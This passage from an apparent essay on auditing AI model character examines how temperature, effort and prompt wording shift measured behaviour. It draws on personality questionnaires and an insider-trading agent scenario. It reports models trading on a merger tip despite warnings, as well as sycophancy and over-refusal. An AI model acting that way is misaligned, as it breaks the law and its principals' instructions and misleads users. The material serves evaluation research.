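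Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 at their default settings changes the effort as well as the model, because Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium. Setting both to high does not fully solve the problem, because Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level. Since May 2026, Anthropic's interface has reported how many tokens a model spent on thinking. An auditor can publish that count beside each deviation rate and use it to check that requesting higher effort had some effect. The check works best on difficult prompts, since recent Claude models may do little or no extra thinking when a question is easy.

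Searching over effort levels takes fairly few samples for single replies, since five levels with 1,000 replies each come to 5,000. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the auditor would add runs with reasoning off at several temperatures. Conversations are harder to search because OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators change the effort partway through, and five levels over 20 turns allow about 95 trillion sequences. An audit could test each level held constant, plus a few patterns that operators are likely to use, such as high effort for the first answer and low effort for routine follow-ups. The highest rate it found would be the worst among the patterns tested, but an untested sequence could be worse.

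## The case for a spread of settings

Supporters of testing a spread argue that a trait's rate can change with the settings, and that a measurement at one setting cannot show how. In the mixed audit of 90 easy and 10 hard prompts, the deviation rate was 11.5% at T = 1 and 22.8% at T = 2. A second model that always broke the criterion on 23 prompts out of 200 and never on the rest would score 11.5% at every temperature. An auditor who tested only at T = 1 would call the two models equal, but an operator who then chose T = 2 would get about twice as many deviations from the first.

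Operators run the same model at different temperatures. DeepSeek ran V3-0324 at 0.3 in its own app, while Atlas Cloud's default for it is 0.7. In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), of the Amsterdam research group Aithos Foundation, call for "heat map" evaluations that cover the full range of settings at which people might deploy a model. Their reason is that "safety is a distribution, not a fixed state".

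Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) go further in a later Aithos paper, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They treat the model, its surrounding software, its sampling settings and its tools together as the thing under test, so the same weights can make several agents that behave differently. On this view, a claim about the model itself would need results from a representative set of deployments. They leave such testing for future work and ran all their main tests at T = 0.7.

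### Curve, average and stability score

An auditor who has tested several settings can report three things. The figures below come from the mixed audit at five settings, from greedy decoding to T = 1.5. The usage shares are invented.

| Output | Result for the mixed audit | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full curve | 10% (greedy), 8.7% (T = 0.5), 9.0% (0.7), 11.5% (1), 17.5% (1.5) | What happens if an operator changes the setting? |
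| Usage-weighted average | 11.6%, if 70% of replies come from T = 1, 20% from 0.7 and 10% from 1.5 | What share of all replies in use break the criterion? |
| Stability score | 8.8 points between the highest and lowest rates | How much does the setting matter? |

The curve is the most useful of these because readers can calculate the average and the range from it but cannot reconstruct it from them. The average suits a claim about what users receive overall. It is the sum of each setting's rate multiplied by its share of use.

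A stability score does not measure whether the behaviour is good. A model that flattered everyone at every temperature would have a range of zero. The index in *The Instability of Safety*, the share of replies that agree with the most common decision, would also be perfect for a model that complied with every harmful request. Scores based on rankings also ignore how high the rates are. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, measures how well rankings agree across conditions such as temperature. If raising the temperature doubled every rate, the agreement would still be perfect because the rankings would not change.

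Sampling noise can also look like instability. If the true rate is 10% on every prompt at all five settings, and the auditor collects 100 replies at each setting, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance alone. When Libert and colleagues compared wordings of a scenario, they calculated the variance between the measured rates and subtracted the amount that sampling would produce, which is p(1 − p) ÷ n for a rate p and n replies. The same correction works for comparing settings.

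### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory is a method from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, for finding the sources of variation in scores. Miller treated an audit's prompts as a sample from a larger pool. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats the judges and the occasion of the test likewise, so each source of variation can make the actual test misrepresent the larger set of possible tests.

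For an audit that runs every prompt at every setting several times, with each reply scored 1 if it breaks the criterion and 0 if not, the equation is

Var(reply) = σ²(prompt) + σ²(setting) + σ²(prompt × setting) + σ²(draw).

The prompt term is large when some prompts produce many more deviations than others. The setting term is large when changing the setting moves the overall rate. The draw term is the variation between repeated replies to one prompt at one setting. Applied to the mixed audit at T = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with equal weight on each, the equation gives these values:

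| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.0403 | 36.7% |
| Setting | 0.0013 | 1.2% |
| Prompt × setting | 0.0016 | 1.5% |
| Draw | 0.0665 | 60.6% |

Temperature accounts for only 1.2% of the variance, even though the deviation rate doubles from 8.7% at T = 0.5 to 17.5% at T = 1.5. Most of the variation between single replies is random and averages out over thousands of replies, but the effect of temperature does not. Temperature can therefore explain a tiny share of the variance and still be strong enough to push a model past a pass threshold.

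A large prompt-by-setting term means prompts respond differently to the setting. In the mixed audit, for example, going from greedy decoding to T = 0.7 barely changes the overall rate, because the hard prompts improve while the easy ones get worse. When this term is large, a single curve for the whole audit is misleading, and the auditor should plot separate curves for groups of similar prompts.

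Measuring the term requires several replies per prompt at each setting, because with only one, a prompt that is sensitive to temperature looks the same as one that had an unlucky draw. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks scored by a judge model, used three runs of everything for this reason.

### Applications to language models

The fullest application is *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Its equation adds terms for the wording of the instructions, the choice of model, and the interactions of temperature with prompts and with wordings. In a safety test, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%, and temperature contributed a negligible amount. Across several applications,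 Messing found that temperature and extra repeats mattered much less than one or two other factors, most often the judge.

These two results are weaker evidence against a spread of settings than they seem. The safety analysis varied only the temperature of the judges, which scored a fixed set of replies. Messing did vary the tested models' temperature, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and exam answers are a poor guide to how often a model flatters people in conversation.

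The split also depends on what the auditor measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas but 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated draws explained 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in number. An auditor who used the originality figures to plan a test of quantity would use too many prompts and too few repeated draws.

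Temperature changes the variance components. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) estimated its variance split at several temperatures and found less uncertainty at 0.2 than at 1 in every model, with the biggest drop in the smaller ones. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated essay scores came from running the judges at T = 0.7 instead of 0. A draw term estimated at one temperature therefore does not apply at another. In the mixed audit, the draw term is 0.016 at T = 0.5, 0.064 at T = 1 and 0.120 at T = 1.5.

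### What a spread costs

An auditor can test five settings without collecting more replies by dividing the existing repeats among them. OpenAI's Model Spec suite collects 20 replies to each of 596 prompts, which is enough for four replies at each of five settings. If the prompts varied as much as those in the mixed audit, the standard error at T = 1 would rise only from 0.83 to 0.95 percentage points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. For an auditor who cares only about those 596 prompts, the standard error would rise more, from 0.23 to 0.52 points.

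When the answer is a single token and the interface provides token probabilities, an auditor can calculate results at any temperature without sampling again. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave models 100 personas and a 30-item moral questionnaire. Sampling ten answers for each pairing of persona and question took 30,000 requests per model. For five OpenAI models, they took the probabilities of the ratings 0 to 5 and recalculated them at each temperature with the softmax formula. To check the calculations, they sampled 50 answers per pairing from the smallest models at T = 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and these agreed well with the calculated results.

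A compromise that needs fewer requests is to run the main audit at one setting and add a small sweep across several. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, where they asked models to assign probabilities to travel destinations and other choices. They used T = 0.2 for the main results and 600 requests to check ten temperatures. Most leading closed models now offer only one setting, so customers can't run even a small sweep on them.

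### Choosing the grid and the weights

Critics also object that the choice of settings is arbitrary, and for a simple average they are right. In the mixed audit, the average over greedy decoding, T = 0.5 and T = 1 is 10.1%, while the average over greedy decoding, T = 1 and T = 2 is 14.8%. The curve is less affected by this choice because adding a point does not change the others, but it can miss a sharp bend between two points. Henselmans and Prinzhorn saw the steepest changes below T = 0.3 in some models, and a grid of 0, 0.5 and 1 has no point between 0 and 0.3. A defensible grid starts from the defaults that services document, such as 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, adds greedy decoding and one higher value, and is fixed before testing begins. Top-p and top-k multiply the number of combinations, so the auditor should add only the ones that operators are known to use.

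Usage weights are harder to defend because companies seldom publish them. The invented shares above give the mixed audit an average of 11.6%. If 40% of replies come from T = 1 and 60% from T = 1.5, as might happen with a model popular for fiction, the average is 15.1%. An auditor can report the average under two or three plausible sets of weights and publish the curve so that operators can apply their own. Without usage data, an auditor can be certain only that the average lies between the lowest and highest points on the curve, provided that nobody uses a setting with a rate outside that range.

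Even if the settings are weighted perfectly, an average can hide a high rate under some of them, like the 20% rate behind the earlier average of 4.7%, so supporters of worst-case testing would reject it. Supporters of a spread can accept most of this criticism and publish the highest rate beside the average, since they have already measured it. The two sides still disagree about whether the model passes, because a worst-case audit fails it on the highest rate alone.

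### Settings, prompts or wordings

The most serious objection is that an auditor might learn more by spending the same money on additional prompts or wordings. Libert and colleagues report that changing the temperature moved violation rates by up to 48 percentage points, while rewording an insider-trading scenario moved them by up to 88.7 points and rewording the scenarios in their main tests moved them by up to 99. These are maximums, and the main tests had many chances to produce a large one, with nine models, three scenarios and five levels of severity, so they don't show that wording typically matters twice as much as temperature. They still make it hard to justify testing ten temperatures with only one wording.

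Other results on wording are mixed. GYROval cites work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which model rankings from different prompt templates agreed poorly on 10 of 25 tasks. Huang, Diggans and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the results more than the wording did. In Messing's MMLU analysis, wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, but this figure excludes a version of the prompt that mistakenly didn't ask for a letter as the answer. Including that version and counting its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

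The variance equation helps with the choice. For n prompts, s settings and r replies to each prompt at each setting,

Var(average rate) = σ²(prompt) ÷ n + σ²(setting) ÷ s + σ²(prompt × setting) ÷ (n × s) + σ²(draw) ÷ (n × s × r).

Extra replies reduce only the last term, while extra prompts reduce every term except the one for settings. The settings term belongs in the equation only if the settings are a sample from a larger range that the auditor wants to describe. Messing instead treats temperature as a fixed "dose", like the amount of a drug in a trial. Both terms that involve settings drop out if the audit averages over a fixed list of settings and tests every one.

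On that basis, an auditor with 3,000 replies to spend on the mixed audit's three settings gets these standard errors:

| Prompts | Replies per prompt at each setting | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 points |

One reply per prompt gives the most precise average, but two cost little precision and make it possible to measure the prompt-by-setting term. The calculation assumes that new prompts are free. If writing a prompt and its rubric costs more than collecting a reply, the best total number of replies per prompt is

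√[(σ²(draw) ÷ σ²(prompt)) × (cost of a prompt ÷ cost of a reply)].

With the mixed audit's variances and a prompt that costs as much as 100 replies, this comes to about 13, or roughly four at each of the three settings.

When each prompt is a separate request, as in a flattery audit, adding new prompts is usually better than rewording old ones, because each new prompt also varies the wording. Adding prompts does not average out the effect of text they all share, such as a system prompt or a questionnaire's instructions, so the auditor has to vary that text directly.

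No number of prompts or wordings at T = 1 will reveal the rate at T = 1.5, however, so the settings have to come from the question and not from what is left of the budget. Three to five are enough for most curves. The auditor should then run the same prompts at every setting, because the prompt term cancels when one setting's rate is subtracted from another's:

Var(difference) = 2 × [σ²(prompt × setting) + σ²(draw) ÷ r] ÷ n.

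Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate the terms before committing the full budget. Thirty prompts at three settings with three replies each would take 270 replies. If the pilot finds a large prompt-by-setting term, the budget should go to more prompts, since extra replies do not reduce that term. If the draw term dominates and prompts are expensive to write, extra replies are worth collecting, mostly at the higher temperatures. The auditor would minimise the noise from draws in the mixed audit's average by collecting nearly three times as many replies at T = 1.5 as at T = 0.5.

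## How far settings move personality questionnaire scores

If a model scored the same at every temperature, the four views on which settings to test would all lead to the same result. Personality questionnaires are a convenient way to check whether scores change with temperature, because each answer is normally a single digit and researchers have given models much the same questionnaires since GPT-3.

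Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe human personality. Openness is about curiosity and imagination, conscientiousness about order and self-discipline, extraversion about sociability, agreeableness about kindness and trust, and neuroticism about worry and moodiness. Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the score. For example, "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism, so a rating of 5 counts as a 1.

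Researchers disagree on whether temperature should matter for questionnaire scores. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, describes the random variation from higher temperatures as irrelevant to what a test measures, though it warns that this variation can change answers substantially. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats stability across temperature, top-p and top-k as a separate kind of reliability, which tests of people have never needed. The first position holds if temperature only scatters answers around a fixed average, which more repeats would recover, but not if temperature moves the average.

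### Six small models at 21 temperatures

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) ran the most detailed temperature sweep in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 9B, Qwen 7B, StripedHyena 7B and MythoMax L2 13B. The prompt told each model to respond as a human taking a personality test and to give only a number. Each model rated each statement once at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 7,560 answers.

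As temperature rose, neuroticism fell and extraversion increased. The other three traits showed no significant link with temperature. The paper does not state how many data points went into each correlation, so the last column below is based on an assumed 21 points, one per temperature, each an average over the six models.

| Trait | Correlation with temperature | Variance explained | Recalculated p-value |
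|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.59 | 35% | 0.005 |
| Extraversion | 0.50 | 25% | 0.02 |
| Agreeableness | −0.19 | 3% | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 3% | 0.49 |
| Openness | 0.02 | 0% | 0.94 |

The assumption of 21 data points is reasonable because if the correlations had used all 126 scores (six models at 21 temperatures), the p-value for agreeableness would have been about 0.04, and the paper would presumably have called it significant.

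Testing five traits raises the chance of a false positive. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 cut-off by five, and at the resulting cut-off of 0.01 the correlation for extraversion is no longer significant. The correlation for neuroticism is still significant, but its size is uncertain because it is based on 21 points (95% interval −0.81 to −0.21).

Even these figures may be too favourable, because they rest on the assumption that scores scatter equally around the trend line at every temperature. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou report that the variance was fairly stable up to about 0.5 and unstable above it, where 15 of the 21 temperatures lie. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 at a high temperature, chance alone gives a 12-item trait score a standard deviation of 0.29, and the average over six models one of 0.12. One answer per statement at each temperature is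 not enough to separate the effect of temperature from this randomness, although Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou argue that covering a range of temperatures should capture it.

Another problem is that averaging over models can hide the effects of temperature. If three models became more agreeable as temperature rose and three became less so, the average could stay flat. The paper describes such effects in individual models as highly likely. The models certainly differed from each other. If the tests comparing models used all 126 scores, the choice of model accounts for about half the variation in agreeableness rankings and a third in extraversion rankings, but only 7% in neuroticism rankings.

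A correlation also does not measure how far a score moved. A trait score that fell from 3.1 to 3.0 in a nearly straight line would have a stronger correlation than one that fell unevenly from 4 to 3. The paper tabulates correlations but not slopes or scores.

Very high temperatures pull every average towards 3, the midpoint of the scale. This could explain both the fall in neuroticism and the rise in extraversion, but only if the models started above 3 on neuroticism and below 3 on extraversion. Chat models often have the opposite profile, although some do score above 3 on neuroticism. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou instead treat temperature as a rough stand-in for creativity and compare their results with research on people, which links neuroticism to lower creativity and extraversion to higher creativity. Drift towards the midpoint is a simpler explanation and should be ruled out first.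 They have posted their data, so anyone can check each model's starting scores.

### Earlier studies that found little movement

Two earlier studies found much smaller effects. *RealBehavior* (2023) tested three of OpenAI's successive GPT-3 models at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, using Big Five questionnaires of 100 and 120 items. It called temperature's influence on the scores "minimal". The choice of model mattered far more. The newest model, text-davinci-003, scored up to 47.8% higher on a trait.

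However, the study's voting procedure hid some of the effect of temperature. At each temperature above 0, the researchers asked every question four times and kept the most common answer. Suppose a model rates a statement 4 in 90% of draws and 5 in the other 10%. If ties are broken at random, the vote produces a 5 only about 3% of the time. Voting therefore moves the result back towards the greedy answer, which doesn't depend on temperature.

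Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, published scores for every condition, so readers can compare the effects of temperature and wording in the same models. They gave a 120-item questionnaire to GPT-4 at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and to two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, at 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Half the runs added the sentence "Answer as if you were a person" to the prompt. The table is calculated from their scores. Its temperature columns use the gap between a trait's highest and lowest scores across the three temperatures, and its wording columns use the difference the extra sentence made at a given temperature.

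| Model | Temperature, average shift | Temperature, largest shift | Added sentence, average shift | Added sentence, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Mixtral | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

All of these shifts are small on a five-point scale. In Llama 2 and Mixtral, adding one sentence moved scores more than changing the temperature from 0.3 to 1, even though the temperature effect was measured as the widest gap among three scores, which tends to make it larger. GPT-4 showed no such difference, and its shifts were about the size of the variation between its own repeated runs. Scores differed much more between models than within any one model. On agreeableness, Llama 2 scored about 2.7 and Mixtral about 4.5.

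Sorokovikova and colleagues ran each condition five times and report a standard deviation of 0.00 for every trait in Llama 2 and Mixtral, even at T = 1. Yet Llama 2's conscientiousness score changed from 3.08 at T = 0.7 to 2.92 at T = 1. This is odd because temperature never changes which answer is most likely, so a model that gives the same answers every time at both temperatures should get the same score at both. The repeats may have shared a random seed, or the software may have returned stored replies. In either case, each score is a single draw, and some of the apparent temperature effect is sampling noise. Sorokovikova and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was the only model, "if any", that responded to temperature, and that their results do not settle whether an effect exists.

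### Question order and wording at temperature 0

Scores can also vary widely when the temperature never changes. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million answers from 25 open-weight models with up to 685 billion parameters. They used a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They ran nearly all the tests at temperature 0 "to minimize variability". The exception was a comparison of reasoning modes, which they ran at 0.6 because reasoning models perform badly at 0.

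The researchers shuffled the questions into 250 different orders. Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, ratings of the same statement had a standard deviation above 0.3. The answers varied about as much when the statements were rewritten to suit a language model, such as by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".

Question order matters because each question and answer becomes part of the input for the next question. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling has no effect when every question starts a new conversation, so an auditor can eliminate this source of variation. Using separate conversations also made small models much more consistent, but the four largest became less consistent, apparently because their earlier answers had been guiding later ones.

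An auditor cannot eliminate wording in the same way, since every question has to be worded somehow. Tosato and colleagues tried 100 paraphrases of each statement. Paraphrasing added significantly more variation than shuffling alone in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones.

How the effect of reordering the questions compares with that of temperature depends on whether the standard deviation of 0.3 refers to single answers or whole traits. For single answers, sampling at T = 1 would produce the same standard deviation if a model rated a statement 4 in 90% of draws and 5 in 10%. Setting the temperature to 0 removes that variation, but reordering the questions can add just as much. An auditor who uses one fixed order at temperature 0 may not notice this, because the scores are nearly the same on every run.

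How much order affects a trait score depends on whether the answers move together. If nine statements each vary by 0.3 independently, their average varies by 0.1, but if they all shift in the same direction, it varies by 0.3. In Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, trait scores varied by 0.3 to 0.4 across prompts, which suggests that prompts can shift many answers at once. This variation is several times the average temperature shift in the table above, though many of the prompts changed the language or the answer labels, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase.

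The evidence suggests that at temperatures between about 0 and 1, changing the prompt moves questionnaire scores more than changing the temperature does. This evidence is not conclusive, because only Sorokovikova and colleagues varied both in the same models, and they tried just two wordings. Above T = 1.5, where many models stop giving usable answers, temperature could easily matter more.

Reasoning made answers less repeatable. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, ratings of the same statement varied more at each higher level of reasoning effort. Turning reasoning on also increased variation in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models that Tosato and colleagues tested. Yet with more reasoning, GPT-OSS and most Qwen3 models assigned a higher probability to the digit they gave. This is probably because the reasoning leads to different answers in different runs, and the model then assigns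 a high probability to whichever answer it reached. An auditor who looked only at the probabilities of the final digit would therefore underestimate how much the ratings vary.

### Evidence from 2026 models

No published study appears to have given a 2026 model a personality questionnaire at many closely spaced temperatures. The nearest is *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 psychological questionnaires in Russian to 22 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4 and Kimi K2.5. The planned temperatures were the default, 0, 0.1 and 1, with three runs at each.

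Providers' restrictions considerably reduced the planned tests. Fifteen models ran at the default, 0 and 1, and two Gemma models ran at 0.1 instead of 0. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5, accepted only the default and 1. If a model's default is also 1, all six of its runs used the same temperature and cannot show the effect of changing it. No model ran above 1, so the study does not cover the range where Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou's results became unstable.

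Within these limits, scores on the BFI-2 and another general personality test were very stable. Scores for anxiety and depression varied most. Fedorinina and colleagues compare this with research on people, whose symptoms also change more than their personality traits.

Part of the contrast may come from the paper's measure of stability, the standard deviation of each score divided by its average, which makes low scores look unstable. A personality score averaging 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4 varies by 10%, while a depression score averaging 0.4 with the same standard deviation varies by 100%. Many models' answers indicate few symptoms, so their averages on these scales are low. The paper notes this problem but reports that some scales with higher averages also varied by more than 200%. It also pools repeated runs across temperatures, so its stability figures do not show how much of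 the variation temperature caused.

Each model received a whole questionnaire in one prompt, so its first answers could influence the rest. When Fedorinina and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, one common theme was avoiding contradictions. These explanations may not describe how the models produced their answers. But if models do keep their answers consistent, one unusual early rating could affect many later ones, and the trait score would vary more than if the answers were independent.

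Studies that use models to imitate human survey respondents give some further evidence, although they measure the imitation rather than the model's own profile. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Grok models filled in a survey for the same simulated people at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. The averages and spread of the three main scores barely changed, and each simulated person's scores stayed strongly correlated across temperatures.

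Average questionnaire scores can stay stable while the correlations between scores change. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* found that, in all three models tested, correlations between scores on different questionnaires moved further from those in human data as the temperature rose above each model's default. Random variation alone could cause this, because it weakens correlations without moving averages. For example, if noise makes up 30% of the variance in each of two scores whose true correlation is 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.35. Researchers can probably ignore moderate temperature changes when measuring a model's average extraversion, but not when studying how traits correlate.

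Researchers can still run a fine-grained temperature sweep on open-weight models such as Gemma 4. In a useful sweep, they would ask each question in a new conversation, repeat it many times at each temperature, publish every model's scores separately and count the unusable answers.

### Whether the scores measure a trait

A score that barely moves with temperature may still not measure personality. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or above, which made them practically one trait. Comparing models before and after instruction tuning suggested that training pushes scores towards what is socially desirable.

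Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) report in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that some models tend to choose high numbers and others low ones, whatever the statement says. This tendency can be mistaken for a trait, but reverse-keyed statements reveal it. A person who worries a lot agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", so people's ratings of the two kinds of statement are negatively correlated. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers agrees with both, which pushes the correlation in the positive direction.

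The correlations for the five traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82 among nearly 21,000 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 models. Meyer and colleagues estimate that this habit accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The habit was weaker in the ten closed models, but still stronger than in the average person.

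Temperature could change how strongly a model tends to agree with statements, which can look like a change in a trait. Suppose a model rates every statement half a point too high, and a 12-item scale has nine ordinary statements and three reverse-keyed ones. The extra agreement adds 0.25 to the trait score. If a higher temperature evens out the ratings and reduces the excess to 0.2, it adds only 0.10. The trait score then falls by 0.15, although the answers contain no new information about the trait. With six statements of each kind, the extra agreement cancels out at any temperature. But a model that agrees with everything then scores exactly 3 on a five-point scale and looks moderate, so auditors should report the two kinds of statement separately.

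Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that models have distinct and repeatable profiles. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, they gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times each in Chinese and in English. The models differed significantly on 19 of 20 dimensions, and their answers were consistent enough to identify which model had produced them. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' findings, because a habit of choosing high numbers is also repeatable. It also need not conflict with the 3% in Zierahn and colleagues' study, since small differences can be detected reliably with enough questions.

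Models also differed in how often they refused to answer. In Shao and colleagues' study, about 13% of the questions got no valid answer even after retries, and the rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek V3.2. An auditor who compares only the valid scores of these two models is comparing answers to different sets of questions.

Above all, a character audit needs scores that predict what the model does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used questions written for language models, about habits such as refusing too readily or adding needless disclaimers. The scores were highly reliable. In the same study, 151 people rated a sample of the models' replies to everyday requests. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and these ratings was 0.09. The highest correlation was for wordiness,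 at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded.

Jung et al. (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reached a similar result with tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

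Those two studies compared different models, but an auditor who changes the temperature needs to know whether a shift in one model's score goes with a shift in its conduct. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, come closest to testing this. They ran 11 models under combinations of three temperatures (0.2, 0.5 and 0.9), three random seeds and three system prompts. Within each model, they checked whether Big Five scores rose and fell with risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of the three ran opposite to the prediction. The study does not isolate the effect of temperature, and these settings may have moved the Big Five scores too little for any link to show.

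Questions about a specific behaviour predicted that behaviour better, but mainly within one conversation. When a model stated how it intended to respond to social pressure and then did a sycophancy task in the same conversation, its stated intentions and its behaviour had a correlation of 0.47. The correlation was much weaker across separate conversations, which are closer to how an auditor would use a questionnaire. A questionnaire score for flattery that stays the same from T = 0 to T = 1 is therefore poor evidence that the model flatters people equally often at both temperatures.

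## How far settings move character in conversation and decisions

A model's answers about itself are weak evidence of how it behaves, so researchers have also varied the temperature while models made decisions, refused requests and argued with users. This made no measurable difference in some tests, but in one, changing the temperature raised the rate of law-breaking from about 3% to about 50%.

### One insider-trading scenario

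That result comes from Henselmans and Prinzhorn, who gave six models a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. The model plays a trading agent at a company close to bankruptcy, and a colleague sends it a tip about an unannounced merger. The colleague adds that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. A run counts as a violation if the model trades on the tip anyway.

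DeepSeek's violation rate rose from about 3% at T = 0 to about 50% at T = 0.5, and Qwen's rose from about 3% to about 25%. Mistral's rate started high and fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero.

With exact greedy decoding, a single scenario should produce violations in every run or in none, so the 3% at T = 0 shows that the runs were not identical. Henselmans and Prinzhorn report run-to-run variability of 3% to 10% at this setting, presumably from the rounding differences that affect any busy server. This variability is small compared with the rise of nearly 50 points.

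A near tie between trading and refusing would explain why the rates climbed most steeply below T = 0.3. Suppose a single two-way choice decides the outcome and the model trades 45% of the time at T = 1. By the odds formula, it never trades under greedy decoding, but it trades 12% of the time at T = 0.1, 34% at T = 0.3 and 40% at T = 0.5. Most of the increase happens below the temperatures that operators commonly use. A real agent writes many tokens before it trades, so this example only illustrates the shape of the curve. For Mistral, the most likely tokens probably led to the illegal trade, and sampling made other outcomes possible.

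The flat results for Claude and GPT are harder to interpret. The models may give the illegal trade such a low probability that it doesn't appear at any ordinary temperature. But some OpenAI models apply a requested temperature only when reasoning is off, so the GPT results could also be flat because the setting was never applied.

### The same scenario in other words

Two weeks later, *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025) compared the original dilemma with 36 variants that differed only in names, punctuation, sentence structure or phrasing. Each variant ran 300 times on each of seven models, at T = 0.7 and top-p = 0.95.

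Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 had no violations under some wordings and violation rates of 70% to 88% under others. Paraphrasing had the largest effect, but even the company's name mattered. Llama broke the law in 43% of runs when it worked for "Meridian Partners" and in 88% when it worked for "Phoenix Asset Management". Sampling noise could explain a gap of about 7 points between two sets of 300 runs, but not the 45-point gap here. The Claude and GPT models' violation rates again stayed near zero.

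The four models that broke the law did so more often under the published wording than under the variants. Either the rewording removed some cue that people do not notice, or the models had learned the behaviour from the published paper during training. If the second explanation is right, the violation rates in the temperature study partly reflect how much each model learned from that paper.

Wording moved the rates further than temperature did, but the two effects are not independent. The table gives estimates of Llama's rates at other temperatures, calculated by applying the odds formula to the rates measured at T = 0.7 and again treating the decision as a single two-way choice.

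| Temperature | Meridian Partners | Phoenix Asset Management | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.3 | 34.1% | 99.1% | 65.0 points |
| 0.7 (measured) | 43.0% | 88.3% | 45.3 points |
| 1 | 45.1% | 80.5% | 35.4 points |

Under greedy decoding, an auditor who happened to write "Meridian" would report a law-abiding model, and one who wrote "Phoenix" would report a model that always breaks the law. Each would get the same result on every rerun. Nobody has tested the Llama model this way, so the figures outside the 0.7 row are predictions.

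### Political stance and assigned personas

A test of political views gives direct evidence of this trade between temperature and wording. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. The test has 62 statements and scores respondents on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to +10. The models answered as themselves, as a centrist, or as a persona from one corner of the compass. For each of these, they sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other details.

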